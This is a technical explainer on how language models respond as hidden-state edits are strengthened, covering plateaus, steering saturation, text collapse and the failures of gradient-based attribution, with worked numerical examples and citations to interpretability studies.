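In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) also found plateaus in six newer models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, including Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-1.7B. However, they rotated hidden states towards chosen directions instead of interpolating between two prompts, so their result doesn't directly contradict the Gemma exception. Repeating the 1,000-pair sweep on Gemma-2-9B would test whether it also has plateaus under interpolation.

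### How mild curves become a step

Experiments on GPT-2 Large in 2025 recorded the hidden state after every layer following the edit. The response curve gradually became flatter at its ends and steeper in its middle with depth. Starting the interpolation at a later layer weakened this effect. When the experimenters moved the edit and the recording point together, the sharpness of the curve depended mainly on the number of layers between them, although early layers sharpened it more than late ones.

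Repeating a mild curve is enough to produce this pattern. Let x be the position of a state between two endpoints, 0 and 1, and suppose that every layer changes it to

s(x) = 3x² − 2x³

This function leaves 0, 0.5 and 1 where they are and moves every other position towards the nearer end.

| Starting position | After 1 layer | After 2 layers | After 3 layers | After 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
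| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.003 | 0.00002 |
| 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.005 |
| 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.995 |

Over four layers, a state that starts at 0.40 moves to 0.35, 0.28, 0.20 and 0.10, while one that starts at 0.60 moves to 0.65, 0.72, 0.80 and 0.90. The rise from 0.1 to 0.9 takes up 61% of the dose range after one layer, but only 20% after four.

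The slope of s is 6x(1 − x), which is 1.5 at the centre. Slopes multiply when one function feeds into another, so the central slope after n layers is 1.5ⁿ, or about 5 after four layers and 58 after ten. An experimenter who compares only the first and last layers would see a jump, even though no single layer contains one.

The layers of GPT-2 Large must have much gentler slopes than this on average. The model has 36 layers, and a central slope of 1.5 at each of 35 layers would multiply to about 1.5 million. An average slope of 1.07 would be enough for a final slope of about 10, and a single layer's curve would then be easy to mistake for a straight line. The example also gives every layer the same midpoint. If the midpoints differed, some layers would push a state back towards the other end.

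### Where in the layer the plateaus arise

The GPT-2 Large experiments separated the effects of attention and the feed-forward part (the multilayer perceptron, or MLP) by freezing one at a time. At every layer, the frozen part's output was replaced with its average over the whole sweep, so it no longer varied with the dose. Freezing the MLPs removed the plateaus completely, while freezing attention had little effect on the curves.

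The test shows that attention and the residual stream could not produce the plateaus in these examples unless the MLP outputs changed with the dose. Freezing those outputs removes both the linear and nonlinear parts of the MLPs' response, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the nonlinear part.

Normalisation was not essential either. A version of GPT-2 Large that other researchers had fine-tuned to work without LayerNorm gave almost the same curves. But most of that model's training took place with LayerNorm, and LayerNorm may still contribute in the ordinary version. Hidden states become shorter near the jump, which makes their direction easier to change.

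The experimenters also computed the MLPs' Jacobian at each dose, which measures how much each output number changes when each input number changes slightly. Its overall size peaked at the dose where the output jumped, so the MLPs were more sensitive at the boundary than on the plateaus. The peak became narrower in later layers. Compounding would cause this even if every layer had an equally wide sensitive zone, because the earlier layers have already moved most states out of that zone. In the table above, only starting positions between 0.4 and 0.6 are still between 0.1 and 0.9 after four layers. The Jacobian's overall size also includes sensitivity in directions that the sweep never takes, so measuring sensitivity only along the sweep's path would be a closer test.

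### Two values or a threshold?

Suppose an edit moves a person's age inside a model from 10 to 50, and the experimenter asks whether the person is old enough to vote. The answer switches from "no" to "yes" at a dose of 0.2, where the age reaches 18. The model may represent the exact age, which changes smoothly with the dose, and a later layer may compare it with 18. But the voting curve would look the same if the model represented age with only two values, "child" and "adult".

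Grant, Han and colleagues define an extreme version of this insensitivity. In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (2025), they call a subspace of the hidden state behaviourally binary if it affects the output only through the signs of its coordinates. Write z and z′ for the coordinates of two hidden states in that subspace. With the rest of the state held fixed, the condition is

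sign(z) = sign(z′) implies f(h) = f(h′)

where f stands for the later computation. If the subspace has one coordinate, 0.1 and 10 give exactly the same output, while 0.1 and −0.1 may give different ones. Repeating s(x) approaches this case, since after enough layers the result depends only on whether x started above or below 0.5.

In a straight sweep, such a coordinate produces a perfect step. If it starts at z_A and ends at z_B with the opposite sign, it crosses zero at

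α* = |z_A| / (|z_A| + |z_B|)

A sweep from −2 to 6 therefore jumps at a dose of 0.25, and one from −6 to 2 jumps at 0.75. Where the jump occurs depends on how far each endpoint is from zero. A sweep from −2 to −8 has no effect at any dose, even though the coordinate changes by 6. With several coordinates, the response can be a staircase. Moving from (−2, −1) to (2, 3) changes the sign of the second coordinate at a dose of 0.25 and the sign of the first at 0.5.

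A coordinate can therefore take many values and still produce a perfect step. The step shows that the layers responsible for this output use only the coordinate's sign. Other parts of the network, or the same layers when answering a different question, could still use its size.

### Switching attention from one word to another

An attention head computes a score for each position in the text and applies a softmax to turn the scores into weights. If only two earlier positions matter, the weight on one of them is the sigmoid of the difference between their scores. If we ignore normalisation, editing the last token's hidden state along a straight line changes this difference at a constant rate. The weight therefore follows an S-shaped curve as the head switches from copying information from one position to copying it from the other.

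This is the same sigmoid that turns logits into probabilities, but here it acts inside the network, so plotting log-odds instead of probabilities doesn't remove it. The frozen-attention result makes the sigmoid an unlikely cause of the plateaus in GPT-2 Large, but those examples came from a small set of sentence pairs. Attention may matter more in a task such as completing a sentence with one of two names, where the answer depends on which name the model copies.

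### Do plateaus suppress noise?

Heimersheim and Mendel looked for plateaus because a theory predicted them. Many researchers think that language models represent more features than a hidden state has dimensions, an arrangement called superposition. Each feature has its own direction, but the directions can't all be at right angles. In a state with 1,000 dimensions, where random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.03, ten active features would typically shift the reading of an absent one by about 0.1.

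Errors of this size may be harmless in a single layer but can grow when every layer computes new features from the noisy readings of the last. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) prove in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* that a network can prevent this by alternating between layers that compute and layers that correct errors. A correction layer takes in yes-or-no features with some interference and returns the same features with much less. With such layers, a network of width d can imitate a circuit whose width grows roughly as d^1.5, at any depth up to a polynomial limit, provided only a few of the circuit's features are active at a time.

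Two ReLU neurons show the principle. A ReLU outputs zero for a negative input and passes a positive one through unchanged. The combination

2 × ReLU(x − 0.25) − 2 × ReLU(x − 0.75)

turns a noisy 0.1 into 0 and a noisy 0.9 into 1. If an experimenter raises the feature steadily from 0 to 1, the output stays at 0 until 0.25, climbs, and stays at 1 from 0.75 onwards. An edit in a random direction adds a little to thousands of features without pushing any of them past 0.25, so it should have almost no effect.

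The plateaus fit this prediction, but Hänni and colleagues call the GPT-2 results only "weak evidence" for error correction. Lawrence Chan, one of their co-authors, argued in a comment on Heimersheim and Mendel's report that the results can be explained without superposition. A model that answers correctly has to give similar outputs for slightly different versions of the same problem, which have slightly different hidden states. Training should therefore flatten the response around real hidden states, but it doesn't constrain the response around artificial ones.

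Heimersheim agreed that plateaus can't show whether a model uses superposition, but replied that Chan's account leaves out the mechanism, because some part of the network still has to absorb the disturbance. The plateaus remain good evidence that later layers reduce the effect of certain edits, but they give little evidence of why.

A test with artificial states counts against a simple version of the theory. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) assembled states from the features found by a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a hidden state into a small number of active features. The assembled states did not have the plateaus that surround real ones. Either the autoencoder did not recover the features that GPT-2 corrects, or not every sparse combination of those features produces a plateau.

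### Testing for protected directions

Error correction has to treat features differently from noise, and Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tested for that difference. They built directions for concepts such as wealth and gender by subtracting average hidden states for paired sentences like "He ran home" and "She ran home". They then rotated unrelated hidden states towards each of two concepts and towards mixtures of the two. For each direction, they found the plateau-breaking angle, the smallest rotation that moved a late hidden state past a chosen distance.

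They assume that the response depends on

w₁|v₁|^p + w₂|v₂|^p

where v₁ and v₂ are the amounts of the edit along the two directions, and w₁ and w₂ are the model's sensitivities to them. If p is 2 and the sensitivities are equal, only the total length of the edit matters, and an equal mixture breaks the plateau as easily as a single concept. If p is above 2, splitting the edit between two concepts weakens it. The mixture then has to be longer by a factor of 2^(1/2 − 1/p).

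A value of 2 could not protect every feature in superposition, because the response would be a quadratic form. A quadratic form can single out at most as many separate directions as the hidden state has dimensions, and superposition involves more features than that.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured a p of about 2.3 for concept directions and about 2 for random ones, with similar results for the concept directions in all six models. The difference is consistent but small. At a p of 2.3, an edit that mixes two equally sensitive directions has to be only about 5% longer than an edit along one of them to leave the plateau. The true value may be higher, because a direction calculated from example sentences only approximates the model's own feature. In a small artificial network whose features they knew, p fell towards 2 as they turned the test directions away from the true ones.

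The result is stronger evidence that some directions are special than that noise suppression causes the plateaus. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim point out that plateaus could also come from a general robustness that the model learned in training, or from layers that return unusual states to the region where natural ones lie. Neither explanation implies that concept directions are more effective than their mixtures, but both are compatible with it.

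Jing, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Layer Importance in Layer-wise Sparsity*, added random noise to the output of one layer in LLaMA-2-7B and tracked the change, relative to the size of the hidden state, through the layers that followed. Noise at 1% of the state's size mostly grew when added in early layers and shrank when added in middle or late ones. Noise at 0.01% grew at every depth they tested. This is the opposite of what a mechanism for correcting small errors should do, since it should work best on the smallest ones. The function s(x) doesn't fit these results either, because it is flat at both ends and would remove a tiny disturbance almost entirely.

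Both results can be true because the scales are so different. Noise at 1% turns a hidden state by about 0.6°, whereas the plateaus in GPT-2 small extended to about 40°. A disturbance could grow to several times its size and still be invisible on a plot whose vertical axis fits a large jump. A plateau therefore means that the edit's effect is small compared with the effect at higher doses, not that the network has erased the edit.

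### Experiments that separate the explanations

Before looking for a mechanism behind a jump, an experimenter should check two other possible causes. The jump may come from the output measure, since a probability can change sharply even when the log-odds change linearly with edit strength. It may also come from moving activations along a straight path that cuts across a curved set of natural states. If neither accounts for the jump, different follow-up experiments can test different explanations.

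| Possible explanation | Follow-up experiment | Supporting result |
|---|---|---|
| Variable with two values | Ask several questions about the edited quantity at every dose | All the answers that change do so at the same dose |
| Threshold on a graded variable | Ask questions with different thresholds at every dose | The jump moves with the threshold |
| Noise suppression | Edit real states along features, mixtures of features and random directions | Single features break the plateau first |
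| Attention switch | Fix the attention weights at their dose-0 values and repeat the sweep | The jump disappears or becomes much less steep |

In the age example, a second question could be whether the person is old enough to become president of the United States, which requires being 35. If the model holds a graded age, this answer should change at a dose of 0.625, compared with 0.2 for the voting answer. If it holds only "child" or "adult", nothing in the edited state distinguishes a dose of 0.3 from a dose of 0.9. Two questions can't rule out the possibility that the model holds a handful of age groups, so the experimenter should test many age thresholds and check whether the dose at which the answer changes shifts smoothly with the threshold.

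Recording the response after each layer helps locate the cause of a sudden jump. If a single layer applied a threshold, the curve would be gradual before that layer and abrupt after it. In GPT-2 Large, the curve sharpens gradually across layers, which fits better with many layers each contributing a little. Their combined effect could still amount to a decision, though not one located in any single layer.

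These explanations can also be true together. An attention head may select one of two words, later MLPs may clean up the result, and the model may then represent a variable with two distinct values. If fixing the attention weights removed the jump, that would show that the attention head's switch was necessary, but the MLPs could still have contributed.

Psychologists have a similar problem with categorical perception, in which people hear a smooth series of speech sounds as separate categories. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) lists three signs of it. People's labels change abruptly at the boundary, they tell sounds apart there better than the labels alone would predict, and their internal representations of two sounds are further apart across the boundary than within a category. A jump in a model's output corresponds only to the first sign. Measuring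 the distance between hidden states at neighbouring doses also tests for the third.

The same work separates learned categories from those imposed by the input's format. For example, 99 has two digits and 100 has three, which could create a boundary between them even if the model had not learned to treat them as different categories. Experiments that sweep between the hidden states of two numbers should therefore include pairs that are equally far apart but have the same number of digits.

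### One jump across hundreds of gates

Neural networks also divide their activation space into regions much smaller than the stable ones. Each ReLU neuron acts as a gate, closed for negative inputs and open for positive ones. In a network made only of these neurons, the states that open the same gates form a polytope (a region with flat sides), within which the output is a linear function of the state. Transformers are not exactly linear within these regions, because of attention, normalisation and smoother activation functions, but the signs of the gate inputs still give a rough map of the regions.

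Janiak and colleagues counted how many of the 4,864 gates in the last layer of Qwen2-0.5B had different signs at doses 0 and 1. The count for a pair of prompts was in the hundreds or thousands. Yet the response curve between dissimilar prompts usually had only one jump.

A gate can switch without causing a jump because a ReLU is continuous. The neuron's output is zero when the gate opens and grows from there, so opening the gate changes the slope of the response but not its value. Suppose that 1,000 gates each change the slope by 0.01. If each change is equally likely to be upwards or downwards, independently of the others, the changes largely cancel and the slope typically ends up about 0.3 from where it started. If the same 1,000 changes are all upwards and close together, the slope rises by 10 and the output changes abruptly.

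Janiak and colleagues infer that stable regions are much larger than polytopes. This is probably right, but the count is indirect evidence. It compares only the two ends of the sweep, so it misses any gate that switches twice, and it doesn't show the doses at which gates switched. By the last layer, the network has already moved most states towards one end or the other, so many of those gates may have switched together at the jump. Counting sign changes between neighbouring doses at every layer would show how many boundaries lie on the plateaus.

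The GPT-2 Large experiments recorded which MLP neurons had positive outputs at each dose and divided the number of changes by the distance the MLP's input had moved. This density rose moderately at the jump in most layers and had no such peak for prompt pairs without plateaus. The input also moved furthest at the jump, so the raw number of changes per dose must have risen even more.

More gate switching doesn't always mean a larger response. In *Flat oceans*, Lanzillotta and Hofmann (2026) edited the weights of small networks that classify handwritten digits, and separated the response that would occur with all gates fixed from the response caused by gates changing. Throughout training, most of the non-linear response came from interactions between the edited layers with the gates fixed. This finding doesn't carry over directly to activation edits, because a plain ReLU network with unchanged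 weights and fixed gates responds linearly to an edited hidden state. Any bend in its response curve must therefore come from gates switching.

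## Saturation and excessive strength

A path between two recorded hidden states ends at a state that the model itself produced, so a response that settles near dose 1 is unsurprising. A steering vector has no such endpoint, yet its response curve often levels off too, which researchers call saturation. The edit may have reached its full effect, or the model may now be repeating a single word.

### Four causes of a flat top

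If steering makes a model's replies more cheerful, the number of cheerful replies out of 100 may stop rising at some dose for several reasons. All 100 replies may already count as cheerful. The mechanism behind the effect may be near its limit. For example, an attention head that already gives 99.9% of its weight to one word can't copy much more from that word, however strong the edit. At very high doses, normalisation removes nearly everything from the hidden state except the added direction, so a stronger edit changes almost nothing. The output may also have collapsed into repetition or fragments, which a judge scores the same way at every dose.

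Other readings from the same sweep help to tell these causes apart.

| Cause | Logit difference | Predictions for unrelated prompts | Generated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| The measure has a ceiling | Still rises | Differ | Fluent |
| The mechanism has all it can use | Flat | Differ | Fluent |
| Only the added direction is left | Flat | Nearly identical | Almost always broken |
| The output has collapsed | May still change | May differ | Broken |

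The invented vector Q levelled off at 40 cheerful replies, but P reached 80 on the same measure, so 40 was not the measure's maximum. If Q's replies were still fluent and answered their prompts, the most likely explanation would be that the mechanism Q acts through had saturated. The experimenter could check this by adding a second vector that works through another part of the network. A further rise in cheerful replies would show that the model could still become more cheerful, even though strengthening Q no longer had that effect.

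A measure can also level off because it misses part of the edit's effect. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* reports that emotion steering at doses of 0.03 or more made Qwen2.5 models produce Chinese words for the target emotion. A count of only English emotion words might level off while the effect of steering was still increasing.

### The large-dose limit

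Taimeskhanov and colleagues derive the normalisation limit from the fact that the residual stream is a sum. If an experimenter adds αv at some layer, the final hidden state is

h(final) = h + αv + R(α)

where h is the state before the edit and R(α) is everything that the later layers add. Each of those layers reads a normalised input, whose size doesn't grow with α. Attention takes a weighted average of vectors computed from such inputs, and the feed-forward part applies a fixed function to them. R(α) therefore stays below some fixed size, while αv grows without limit.

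The last normalisation then divides the sum by its length. Leaving out the learned weights of RMSNorm, for positive doses this gives

(h + αv + R(α)) / |h + αv + R(α)| → v / |v|

At large positive doses, the logits approach the values that the model would compute from v alone, regardless of the prompt. An experimenter can calculate these values without running any prompt and compare them with the logits at the highest dose. At large negative doses, the state approaches −v. With RMSNorm, this reverses the sign of every logit, so the most likely token at one extreme is the least likely at the other.

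We can see how slowly the limit is approached by taking a state of length 10 and a unit vector v perpendicular to it, and ignoring R(α).

| Dose | Angle turned | Part of the normalised state (length 1) still along h |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7° | 0.995 |
| 10 | 45° | 0.71 |
| 100 | 84.3° | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 89.4° | 0.01 |

The first 10 units of dose turn the state by 45°, and the 900 units between 100 and 1,000 turn it by only 5°. At high doses, the part that depends on the prompt shrinks in proportion to 1/α, so ten times the dose leaves a tenth of it. A probability near its ceiling levels off faster. If the log-odds rise linearly with dose, each equal increase in dose divides the remaining gap by the same factor, and the gap soon becomes negligible. A log-log plot of the gap against the dose distinguishes the two cases, because a 1/α approach gives a straight line and an exponential one bends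 downwards.

The proof covers only the edited positions. If the edit applies to the prompt but not to the generated tokens, those tokens keep their own states in the sum, and their predictions can still differ.

Normalisation can also flatten a curve at much lower doses if it acts on the edit itself. Liu (2026, *Leverage Is Not Reach*) steered models by changing single neurons in the feed-forward layers, each of which adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream. Gemma models normalise the feed-forward output before adding it, so a neuron's contribution stops growing however high the experimenter sets its activation. In Liu's tests, no setting raised the cosine between the state and the neuron's vector above 0.19, a turn of about 11°, and the text stayed coherent. Adding the same vector directly to the residual stream turned the state much further.

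### Tokens that rise and then fall

For moderate doses, Taimeskhanov and colleagues analyse a simplified model without normalisation or later layers. Its vocabulary is divided into equal-sized groups of tokens, one per concept, and every context contains tokens from only one group. A token has the same probability after every context from its own group, and a lower probability after contexts from other groups. The model stores a freely chosen vector for each context, multiplies it by a matrix to get the logits, and has learned the training probabilities perfectly. Taimeskhanov and colleagues acknowledge that real contexts mix concepts and that abstract concepts rarely correspond to fixed sets of words.

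The steering vector is the usual difference of averages, here between contexts that show the target concept and contexts that don't. Steering with it changes the probability of token z to

p_α(z) = p(z)e^(αM(z)) / Σ p(z′)e^(αM(z′))

where M(z) is the token's average log-probability in the first set of contexts minus its average in the second. The sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary and makes the probabilities add up to 1.

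The slope of this function is

p_α(z) × [M(z) − average M]

where the average weights each token by its current probability. A token therefore becomes more likely as long as its M is above the average. Steering keeps moving probability towards tokens with a high M, which raises the average until it overtakes almost every token. Only tokens with the highest M keep rising, and only those with the lowest M fall throughout.

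The table follows four invented tokens, with probabilities in per cent. The concept is joy, and "ecstatic" and "happy" belong to it.

| Dose | "ecstatic" (M = 3) | "happy" (M = 2) | "fine" (M = 0) | "sad" (M = −1) | Joy words together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 5 | 85 | 10 | 5 |
| 1 | 2 | 29 | 67 | 3 | 31 |
| 2 | 10 | 68 | 21 | 0.3 | 78 |
| 3 | 28 | 69 | 3 | under 0.1 | 97 |
| 4 | 52 | 48 | 0.3 | under 0.1 | over 99 |
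| 8 | 98 | 2 | under 0.1 | under 0.1 | over 99 |

The probability of "happy" peaks between doses 2 and 3 and is almost zero by dose 8. The total probability of the joy words reaches its maximum at about dose 4 and stays there, so a plot of the total doesn't show that between doses 4 and 8 the model goes from producing either of two words to nearly always producing the same one.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the target concept's total always rises with the dose, and they write it as a tanh curve. Their formula allows the dose axis to be stretched unevenly, and with enough stretching nearly any smooth rise from 0 to 1 is a tanh curve. The theorem tells us more about the log-odds, which can't rise faster per unit of dose than the gap between the highest and lowest M. In the example that limit is 4, and the log-odds rise by 2.1 per unit at the start and 2.4 between doses 3 and 4, so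 the curve is close to an ordinary sigmoid.

Most other concepts become less likely at both extremes of steering strength. Taimeskhanov and colleagues write that these concepts return to their unsteered probability, but under their formula the probability goes to zero.

Their result that cross-entropy grows with the square of a small dose assumes a perfectly trained model. Changing a model at the minimum of its training loss can only make it worse, and the loss is flat near that minimum. A real model isn't at an exact minimum for new text, so some small dose could in principle improve it slightly. If the quadratic rule holds, doubling a small dose doubles the gain in the concept's log-odds but quadruples the increase in cross-entropy. The rule has to fail at large doses, where the predictions stop changing and cross-entropy levels off.

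### Eleven models and twelve concepts

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on a one-layer network they trained and on ten published models with up to 8 billion parameters, from the GPT-2, Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Llama 2 and Mistral families. They tested twelve concepts, including joy, lying, sycophancy, mathematics and medicine. They built each vector from 500 texts that expressed the concept and 500 that didn't, and usually added the vector to every position of the prompt at a middle layer.

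At a dose of 200, the likeliest next tokens were usually easy to connect to the concept, such as "ecstatic" and "laughter" for joy or "algebra" and "Pythagorean" for mathematics. As the dose increased, most of the plotted tokens rose in probability and then fell, while a few kept rising. The plots included only the eight likeliest tokens at the highest dose, so they show little about the rest of the vocabulary. The simplified model's prediction that the tokens with the highest M become likeliest at high doses failed in most settings, and generally held only for edits at the last layer. After an edit at an earlier layer, the remaining layers influence which tokens become likeliest, and the simplified model doesn't include those layers. With edits at early layers, the likeliest tokens at high doses often had nothing to do with the concept.

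The concept probability curves were sigmoidal in most cases, and in the appendix, the researchers call the prediction "more often true than false". The curves were cleaner for joy than for lying, less consistent for Llama 2 than for the other models, and erratic in early layers. Some curves dipped because a dash or a full stop became the most likely token. When the researchers steered the smallest Gemma model towards "evil", the curve rose early, dipped, and rose again. The judge model had counted words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil, and a stricter judge prompt removed most of the early rise. They wrote that prompt to correct the unexpected curve, so the cleaner result supports the need for careful judge instructions more than it supports the theorem.

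Under the usual judge prompt, any word linked to the concept also counted, even in a sentence that made no sense. A reply that repeated "joyful" 50 times would count as a full success. The flat top of these curves can therefore include collapsed text, and the curves can't show where the collapse began.

The cross-entropy results were more uniform. On a million tokens of web text, cross-entropy rose in every model as the dose moved away from 0 in either direction, and levelled off at large doses.

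### How soon the text breaks down

Liu measured the dose at which collapse begins, defining dose as the added vector's length divided by the hidden state's length. At a dose of 1, a vector at right angles to the hidden state turns it by 45°. Liu added the vectors of randomly chosen neurons in eight models and counted the text as collapsed when fewer than about 30% of its pairs of neighbouring words were distinct. This test detects repetition but not fluent nonsense.

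In seven of the models, the text collapsed at an average dose between 1.37 and 1.79. For the state of length 10 in the earlier table, this adds a vector of length 14 to 18 and turns the state by 54° to 61°. About half of the normalised state's length is then still along its original direction, so the large-dose limit is a poor explanation for any plateau at doses where the model still writes well.

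Gemma-3-4B was the exception and collapsed at a dose of 0.31, after a turn of only 17°. Liu attributes this to its hidden states, in which a single dimension carries almost all the length. A rough calculation supports this explanation. If that dimension holds 95% of the squared length, the other dimensions together have only 22% of the length. An edit at a dose of 0.31 is then 1.4 times as long as the rest of the state, close to the ratio at which the other models collapsed. But this evidence comes from one unusual model, and across all eight models, the link between this concentration and the collapse dose wasn't statistically significant.

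Raw steering coefficients can give the opposite ranking from Liu's scale, on which a Mistral 7B model tolerated the highest dose of all eight models. *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* (2026) found Mistral 7B the most fragile of the models it tested. Mistral produced usable text at every tested coefficient from −2.5 to 2.5 but none at −6, while other models tolerated larger values. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the studies used different vectors and raw coefficients have no common unit. The failure at −6 also shows that sweeps should check coherence at negative doses.

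The usable range can end quickly as strength increases. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) steered Qwen3.5-27B at 16 layers at once and scored the coherence of 313 replies at each strength. All 313 passed the threshold at strength 1, 63 at strength 3, and 4 at strength 5.

In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) varied the steering strength in Llama-3.3-70B and the newer Qwen3.6-27B. A dose of 1 equals the average gap, measured along the steering direction, between replies that show a trait and replies that don't. In one test, they used a system prompt to make Llama dismissive to people in distress, then tried to restore compassion by steering. A dose of 2 raised the compassion score from 25 to 78 out of 100, close to the 81 that Llama scored with a compassionate prompt and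 no steering. Coherence was 87, compared with 94 with the compassionate prompt alone. In a similar test of honesty, the best dose was 4.

At doses of 4 and above, the compassionate replies grew from about 360 tokens to about 1,000. Herbster and colleagues cut off replies at 1,024 tokens, so many might otherwise have been much longer. Length isn't a reliable warning sign in every model. In Qwen3.6-27B, replies became steadily less natural, as measured by cross-entropy, without getting longer.

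A dose that looks safe in single replies may still be too high. At the doses Herbster and colleagues chose as best, ordinary steering lowered the models' scores on three tests of general ability. In ten-turn conversations, the compassionate replies became less coherent from turn to turn. A maximum dose should therefore come from a test as long and demanding as the intended use.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest choosing the dose in two steps. The experimenter first finds the highest dose before clear degeneration, then searches below it for the dose at which the model expresses the concept most strongly while the rise in cross-entropy stays under a set limit. Doses above that upper bound also don't belong in the data when fitting a response curve.

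### Slopes measured on a plateau

Saturation also causes trouble for researchers who never run a sweep. Full patching needs a separate run for each component, and a large model has far too many components to test this way. Gradients take much less compute. A gradient lists how fast the output changes as each number in a hidden state changes, and one backward pass computes it for every state at once. Multiplying the gradient by h_B − h_A gives the slope of the response curve at the point where the researcher took the gradient. If the curve is a straight line, that slope equals the effect of the full patch.

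In general, the full effect is the integral of the slope along the path:

f(h_B) − f(h_A) = ∫₀¹ slope(α) dα

where f is the output and slope(α) is the gradient at dose α multiplied by h_B − h_A. On a plateau the slope is near zero, whatever happens at other doses.

When the dose α is the input to the two-neuron noise filter from earlier, 2 × ReLU(α − 0.25) − 2 × ReLU(α − 0.75), raising α from 0 to 1 increases the output by 1. The slope is 0 at both ends of this range, so someone relying on the gradient from either unedited run would conclude that the hidden state has no influence on the output. Between 0.25 and 0.75 the slope is 2, and multiplying it by the width of that interval, 0.5, gives the correct total of 1.

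Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), turn this into a method for dividing the effect among the parts of an input. The user chooses a baseline x′, such as a black image, and takes gradients at many points on the straight line from x′ to the real input x. The credit for the i-th number in the input is

(x_i − x′_i) × average gradient for i along the line

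The credits add up to f(x) − f(x′), so if the output differs between x and x′, the credits can't all be zero, even if the gradient is zero at x.

The path affects how credit is divided among the inputs, but not the total. Suppose the output is x₁ × x₂ and both inputs rise from 0 to 1. Both gradients are 0 at the start. Along the straight line, each input gets half the credit. If x₁ rises before x₂, x₂ gets all the credit, because the output changes only while x₂ is rising.

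The number of points matters too. If the whole response happens within 2% of the dose range, the slope in that interval is 50. Gradients taken at ten evenly spaced points would usually miss the jump and add up to 0. If one point landed on the jump, they would add up to 5. Comparing the sum with the difference between the two endpoint outputs reveals either error.

### Attribution patching at saturated points

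Attribution patching applies the single-gradient shortcut to hidden states, estimating the effect of each patch as the gradient in the unpatched run multiplied by the difference between the two recorded states. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues showed in 2024 that saturated attention makes this estimate miss important components.

If an attention head chooses between two positions and the first scores 7 higher, the softmax gives the first a weight of 0.9991. A patch that reverses the difference to −7 lowers that weight to 0.0009, so the head switches almost completely. The gradient at the starting point predicts a drop of only 0.013, about an eightieth of the real one. Kramár and colleagues corrected this by recomputing the attention weights with the patched values and using the gradient only for the rest of the network. They also found that a component's direct effect on the output sometimes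 nearly cancelled its effect through later layers. The estimate is then close to zero, and a small error in either part can cause the component to be missed. They addressed this by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time and combining the results.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov instead combined attribution patching with integrated gradients in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024). Their method averages gradients from several points between the two inputs. This takes a few extra passes, but far fewer than patching every component would.

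Liu reports a more recent failure of the single gradient, at the low end of a response curve. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B can make the model multiply when a prompt asks it to add. Adding the neuron's vector had no visible effect until the state had turned by about 17°, when the model switched to multiplication. The text broke down at around 57°. The gradient at dose 0 ranked this neuron last among 61, while curvature, the rate at which the slope changes, ranked it first. But when Liu ranked 200 neurons by curvature, the search selected neurons in a Qwen model that had no effect on their own. Liu makes no claim about integrated gradients. The switch to multiplication also develops over several generated tokens, so a gradient for the next token alone might miss it even at a better dose.

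In *Compact but Moving*, Chen and Liu (2026) compared the single gradient with the full integral in a small recurrent network that predicts how two discs move and bounce in a square arena. They patched the network's 192-number state to change a disc's velocity, then let the network predict the next eight time steps. Across three trained copies of the network, the gradient at the unpatched state missed the true change by 19% to 42% of its size when there were no collisions. When the edit changed a later collision, the error was 62% to 116%, and an error above 100% is worse than predicting no change. The gradients were reliable for small edits. They almost perfectly ranked the effects of 52 edits around the patched state, each a tenth as large as the patch.

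Chen and Liu then computed the slope at 33 doses between the unpatched and patched states and integrated it. The result differed from the true change by at most about four parts in a million. The exact integral always equals the true change, so the match confirms only that 33 doses were enough for this network, whose response must have been fairly smooth. Chen and Liu don't describe the single gradient's error as saturation, and the network has no normalisation layers. A single gradient can misestimate the change whenever the slope varies along the path, even if the curve has no plateau.

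## Averaging curves and comparing them across inputs and settings

A dose sweep gives one response curve for each input, but most studies plot the mean over many prompts. The mean can have a shape that none of the individual curves has.

### How abrupt switches average to a gradual curve

Suppose ten prompts each switch abruptly from a response of 0 to a response of 1, at thresholds of 0.05, 0.15, 0.25, up to 0.95. At a dose of 0.1, one prompt has switched, so the mean response is 0.1. At 0.5, five have switched, so the mean is 0.5. If an experimenter tests eleven evenly spaced doses from 0 to 1, the means fall on a straight line, although no prompt responds gradually.

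When every prompt switches once, the mean response at any dose is the share of prompts with a threshold below that dose. The mean curve is a straight line if the thresholds are evenly spread and S-shaped if they cluster around 0.5. Averaging can't make gradual responses look abrupt, because the slope of the mean is the mean of the individual slopes and so never exceeds the steepest of them. A jump in the mean therefore shows that at least some prompts jump.

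Pharmacologists measure a graded response, such as a fall in blood pressure, as an amount in one subject. They count all-or-none (quantal) responses, such as whether a headache stops, across a population. The midpoint of a graded curve is the dose that gives half of the maximum effect in that subject. On a quantal curve, it is the dose at which half of the subjects who can respond have done so.

A single cell can also respond in an all-or-none way. *Properties of cell signaling pathways and gene expression systems* (2018) gives the example of immature frog eggs, which either mature or don't, even though the dose of the triggering hormone can vary continuously. *Conversion of graded phosphorylation into switch-like nuclear translocation via autoregulatory mechanisms* (2016) reports a graded response in the signalling protein ERK, which needed about 39 times as much growth factor to reach 90%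 of its maximum response as to reach 10%. But that measurement came from western blots, which pool the protein from many cells, so it's impossible to tell from the curve alone how a single cell responds.

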